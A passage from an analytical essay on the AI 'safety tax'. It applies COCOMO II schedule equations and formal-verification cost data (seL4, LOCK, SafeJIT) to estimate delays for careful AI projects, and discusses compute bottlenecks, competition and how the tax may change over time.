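The exponent F is at least 0.28, and is higher for projects whose effort grows faster than their size. In the manual's example, a project of 100,000 lines with F = 0.328 needs about 587 person-months of work and takes about 30 months with an average of 20 people. The constants come from 161 real projects.

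When we compare two projects with the same F, the 3.67 cancels out:

time ratio = (effort ratio)^0.328

Ten times the effort takes only 2.13 times as long because, in the equation, a larger project also has a larger team. The next table applies this to a careless project that takes two years and, according to the equation, has about 13 people. The last column shows what happens if the careful project can't hire anyone else.

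| Effort multiplier | Similar software ratio | Extra time | Total time | Average team | Total time with 13 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | LOCK's critical software | 16% | 28 months | 17 | 38 months |
| 2.5 | seL4 without tools, against Pistachio (2.3) | 35% | 32 months | 24 | 60 months |
| 3.4 | seL4 without tools, against the SLOCCount estimate | 50% | 36 months | 29 | 82 months |
| 10 | seL4 with tools, against its own code | 113% | 51 months | 60 | 240 months |

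If the team can grow, effort has to rise to about 3.4 times the original before the project takes 50% longer, which is Yudkowsky's figure. Most of the first-time figures for seL4 reach that level, but LOCK's don't. If the team can't grow, time rises in proportion to effort, so even LOCK's 58% increase in effort is enough to reach Yudkowsky's 50%. Few people have experience in alignment research, so a real project might start close to the last column, where the team can't grow, and move away from it as it trained more people or used AI agents.

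The equation was inaccurate for the two systems with recorded times. For seL4's full multiplier of 10.3, it predicts a delay of 115%, but the actual delay was 65%. One reason is that the proof had already lengthened the time spent on the code, which serves as the baseline. For SafeJIT, the equation predicts that a multiplier of 10 to 40 would make the work take 2.1 to 3.4 times as long, but time rose by the same factor as effort because Ebner directed the agents alone.

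A developer in a race could also pay to go faster. In COCOMO II, cutting a schedule to 75% of its normal length takes 43% more effort, and the model has no setting for a shorter schedule. A project with a multiplier of 2.5 could thus finish in 24 months instead of 32, as fast as the careless project at its normal pace, but with 3.6 times the effort. A project with a multiplier of 10 would still need 38 months. The careless project could also pay to hurry, and would then finish in 18 months.

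### Where more staff would not help

COCOMO II describes projects whose pace depends mainly on people's work. AI research also needs a lot of computing for experiments, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as a possible bottleneck, along with labor, data and computing for training.

It is unclear how far researchers can make up for scarce computing. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this from the hiring and computing of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Its measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 when researchers and computing can easily replace each other and 0 when they are useful only in fixed proportions. The estimate was 2.58 in a model that counts all research computing alike. It was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in a model that assumes researchers need experiments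 close to the size of the latest models.

We can't tell from the data which is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast. The researchers thought that computing for experiments would probably still limit progress. Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that labor can probably replace computing more easily in AI research than in other industries, and that there is a good chance the limit won't matter until late in a software intelligence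 explosion.

Even unlimited computing wouldn't let all research happen at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and that a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work. AI agents are easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their logs. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, which is a particular problem for safety work, as SafeJIT's faulty hardware model showed.

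If half of our two-year project is training runs that nobody can shorten, and alignment multiplies the staff's effort by 2.5, only the other 12 months get longer, by 35%, and the project takes 28 months instead of 32. If the careful team also trains four models in turn and tests each for two months before going on, the testing adds eight months regardless of staff size, for a total of 36. The equation could therefore overestimate or underestimate the schedule, and the number of tests that have to happen one after another may matter more than the effort multiplier.

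### Can the ratios be extrapolated?

The ratios look too low because the software records leave out failed projects. If 40% of verified projects failed, as in Kahneman's story, and each failure spent as much as a success, the average cost per success would be 1.67 times what the records of successful projects show. A multiplier of 2.5 would become 4.2, assuming ordinary projects never fail. The true correction is probably smaller, because ordinary projects do fail and many failed projects stop early. An average over many attempts also offers little reassurance to someone building a dangerous AI, because a failed attempt might leave no one able to try again.

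The small size of the verified systems is a more serious problem, because proof effort seems to grow with the square of what a team sets out to prove. In the earlier example, a system ten times larger had a multiplier of 11 instead of 2 when the team proved it in one piece. By the COCOMO II equation, the delay would rise from 26% to 120%. Leike, however, expected the cost of alignment training to hardly depend on the size of the model. The estimate for advanced AI therefore depends heavily on whether alignment effort scales more like training or more like proof.

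Another problem is that the first verified system of its kind costs far more than a repeat. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) distinguishes problems that people solve once from those that return as a technology advances. Fire-resistant materials work in tall buildings as well as low ones, but computer security needs new work whenever the underlying systems change. If one research effort could find an alignment method that works for AI of any ability, the percentage would hardly matter. Leike says the question would then be whether humanity could raise enough money to find it in time.

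But the first-time ratios are the relevant ones for the first advanced AI, because the careful project may still have to discover how to align it.

The overall tax could be lower if only a small part of the system needs expensive assurance. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the EA Forum, proposes using special agents for the few tasks that could cause a catastrophe, much as companies let only a few trusted employees use the bank account. If these agents cost 100 times as much to run as ordinary ones, the overall tax is about 10% when they handle 0.1% of actions and about 500% when they handle 5%.

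The same arithmetic works for development. If the software that contains an AI took up 5% of a project's effort, verifying it at a multiplier of 10 would raise the total effort by 45%. With enough new staff, that would add about three months to a two-year project. Limiting the extra effort to a small part of the work is the most promising way to keep the tax low, but it depends on knowing where the danger is. A capable system could do harm through tasks that look routine, and someone would still have to develop an agent that deserves the extra trust.

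For a product, the best baseline is whatever a careless rival would actually sell, which would probably be helpful and well-behaved in ordinary use. An unaligned AI that nobody wants is a poor baseline. A rocket that explodes is cheaper than one that doesn't, but no one calls the difference a safety tax. Yudkowsky's comparison, however, uses the unaligned AI to estimate a deadline. An unaligned superintelligence might be worthless even to its builder, but if its builder doesn't realize this, everyone else has only as long as it takes to build to finish an aligned one.

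All of these adjustments assume that the careful project can succeed. At the maximum tax in the LessWrong entry, an aligned system is useless, so there is no cost multiplier, just as there is none for an abandoned proof. Such cases can't be usefully averaged with the others, since even a 1% chance of an infinite cost makes the average infinite. It is clearer to estimate separately the chance that no available method works, however much is spent, and the multiplier if one does.

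The software records help estimate only the multiplier, not the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues in *AI safety tax dynamics* that there must be some way to build a mind that does useful and safe thinking, even if the first such minds need a lot of oversight. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone will find that way in time or be able to recognize it.

### How large a tax competition allows

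Whether a developer can accept a given tax depends on what it is competing for. Kokotajlo imagines a project whose AI would be twice as capable as a rival's at half the price, but would take 100 days longer to build. If AI can improve itself so quickly that the first such system gains control of the future, that project loses. Even LOCK's multiplier of 1.58 would add almost four months to a two-year project, which would also be too long in that case.

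In Kokotajlo's scenario of gradual economic change over several decades, a delay hardly matters, and the systems with the best performance for their cost win. If powerful groups spend years trying to outmaneuver one another, performance matters most, because each group needs the best possible AI advice and can afford it.

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch. Suppose a company spends as much on developing its model as on running it, and can't let total costs rise by more than 10%. It could then accept a 20% increase in one of those costs if the other stayed the same. The lowest development ratio in the software records is 26%, so almost any of them would be too high if applied to the whole system. Aircraft makers can bear much higher ratios because their competitors have to meet the same standard.

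Delay also has a limit, which depends on how far ahead the careful developer is. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates how much time would be available for safety work under different political conditions. Solving the COCOMO II equation for the effort multiplier gives the largest value that would fit into each period, again for a project that would otherwise take two years.

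| Where the time comes from | Time available | Largest multiplier if the team can grow | Largest multiplier if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company uses up its own lead | 2–9 months | 1.3–2.6 | 1.1–1.4 |
| The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | 3.4–16 | 1.5–2.5 |
| Countries cooperate closely | 10 years | About 240 | 6 |

A company acting alone could manage something like LOCK's formal assurance if it had a good lead and could hire quickly, but it could not manage most of seL4's first-time multipliers. With a lead secured by the government, it could manage all of them at the upper end of the range if it found the staff. The 240 figure is far outside the data behind the equation and indicates only that effort would no longer be the main obstacle.

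*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of another plan for a responsible company, assumes a similar lead of 1 to 12 months. According to the summary, if such a company solves alignment and the solution is cheap to use, competitors will adopt it. If it is expensive to use, those who are racing hard will refuse it even if it is offered for free, and could overtake the leader while the leader pays the alignment tax. The leader would then need regulation or an agreement that made everyone pay. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarizes an economic model with the same basic conflict, in which spending on safety leaves a competitor less to spend on performance.

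Leike could accept a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax for AI systems that do alignment research, and no slowdown in the speed tests was larger than that. He would not, however, accept the same increase in calendar time.

### A tax that changes as AI advances

The estimate so far is a single number, but the tax may rise and fall as AI becomes more capable. Cotton-Barratt measures the tax as spending on safety divided by spending on capabilities. For most dangerous technologies, he expects it to start low, peak while people are learning to make them safe, and then settle at a long-run level. He thinks the height of the peak matters most for cooperation. Keeping everyone safe should be fairly easy if the tax never exceeds 0.1%, but very hard if safety ever requires 1,000 times as much spending as capabilities. A sudden rise is harder to manage than a gradual one, and people may accept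 a high tax more readily if it is temporary.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax needed to prevent an existential catastrophe to peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks it is low for systems about as capable as people, because they would struggle to build up power of their own. Much stronger systems could draw on safety research by their predecessors. In between, AI might automate capabilities research well before safety research, partly because progress in capabilities is easier to measure.

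Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this, and the expected fall after the peak depends on AI becoming good at judging what is safe. Will Aldred, a commenter, gave only a 30–40% chance that superintelligence will by default be competent enough at philosophy to avoid causing a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was relying on a narrower skill, reasoning well about factual questions that no one can yet test, such as whether an AI would do something people would later regard as terrible. Developers could train that skill on problems with known answers, but they would still have to trust the AI's answers when they can't check them.

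If he is right about the peak, even an accurate measurement of the tax on today's models would underestimate the tax in the period that matters most. He therefore recommends preparing before the peak for the political cooperation that a high tax would require, and speeding up uses of AI that would make such cooperation easier.
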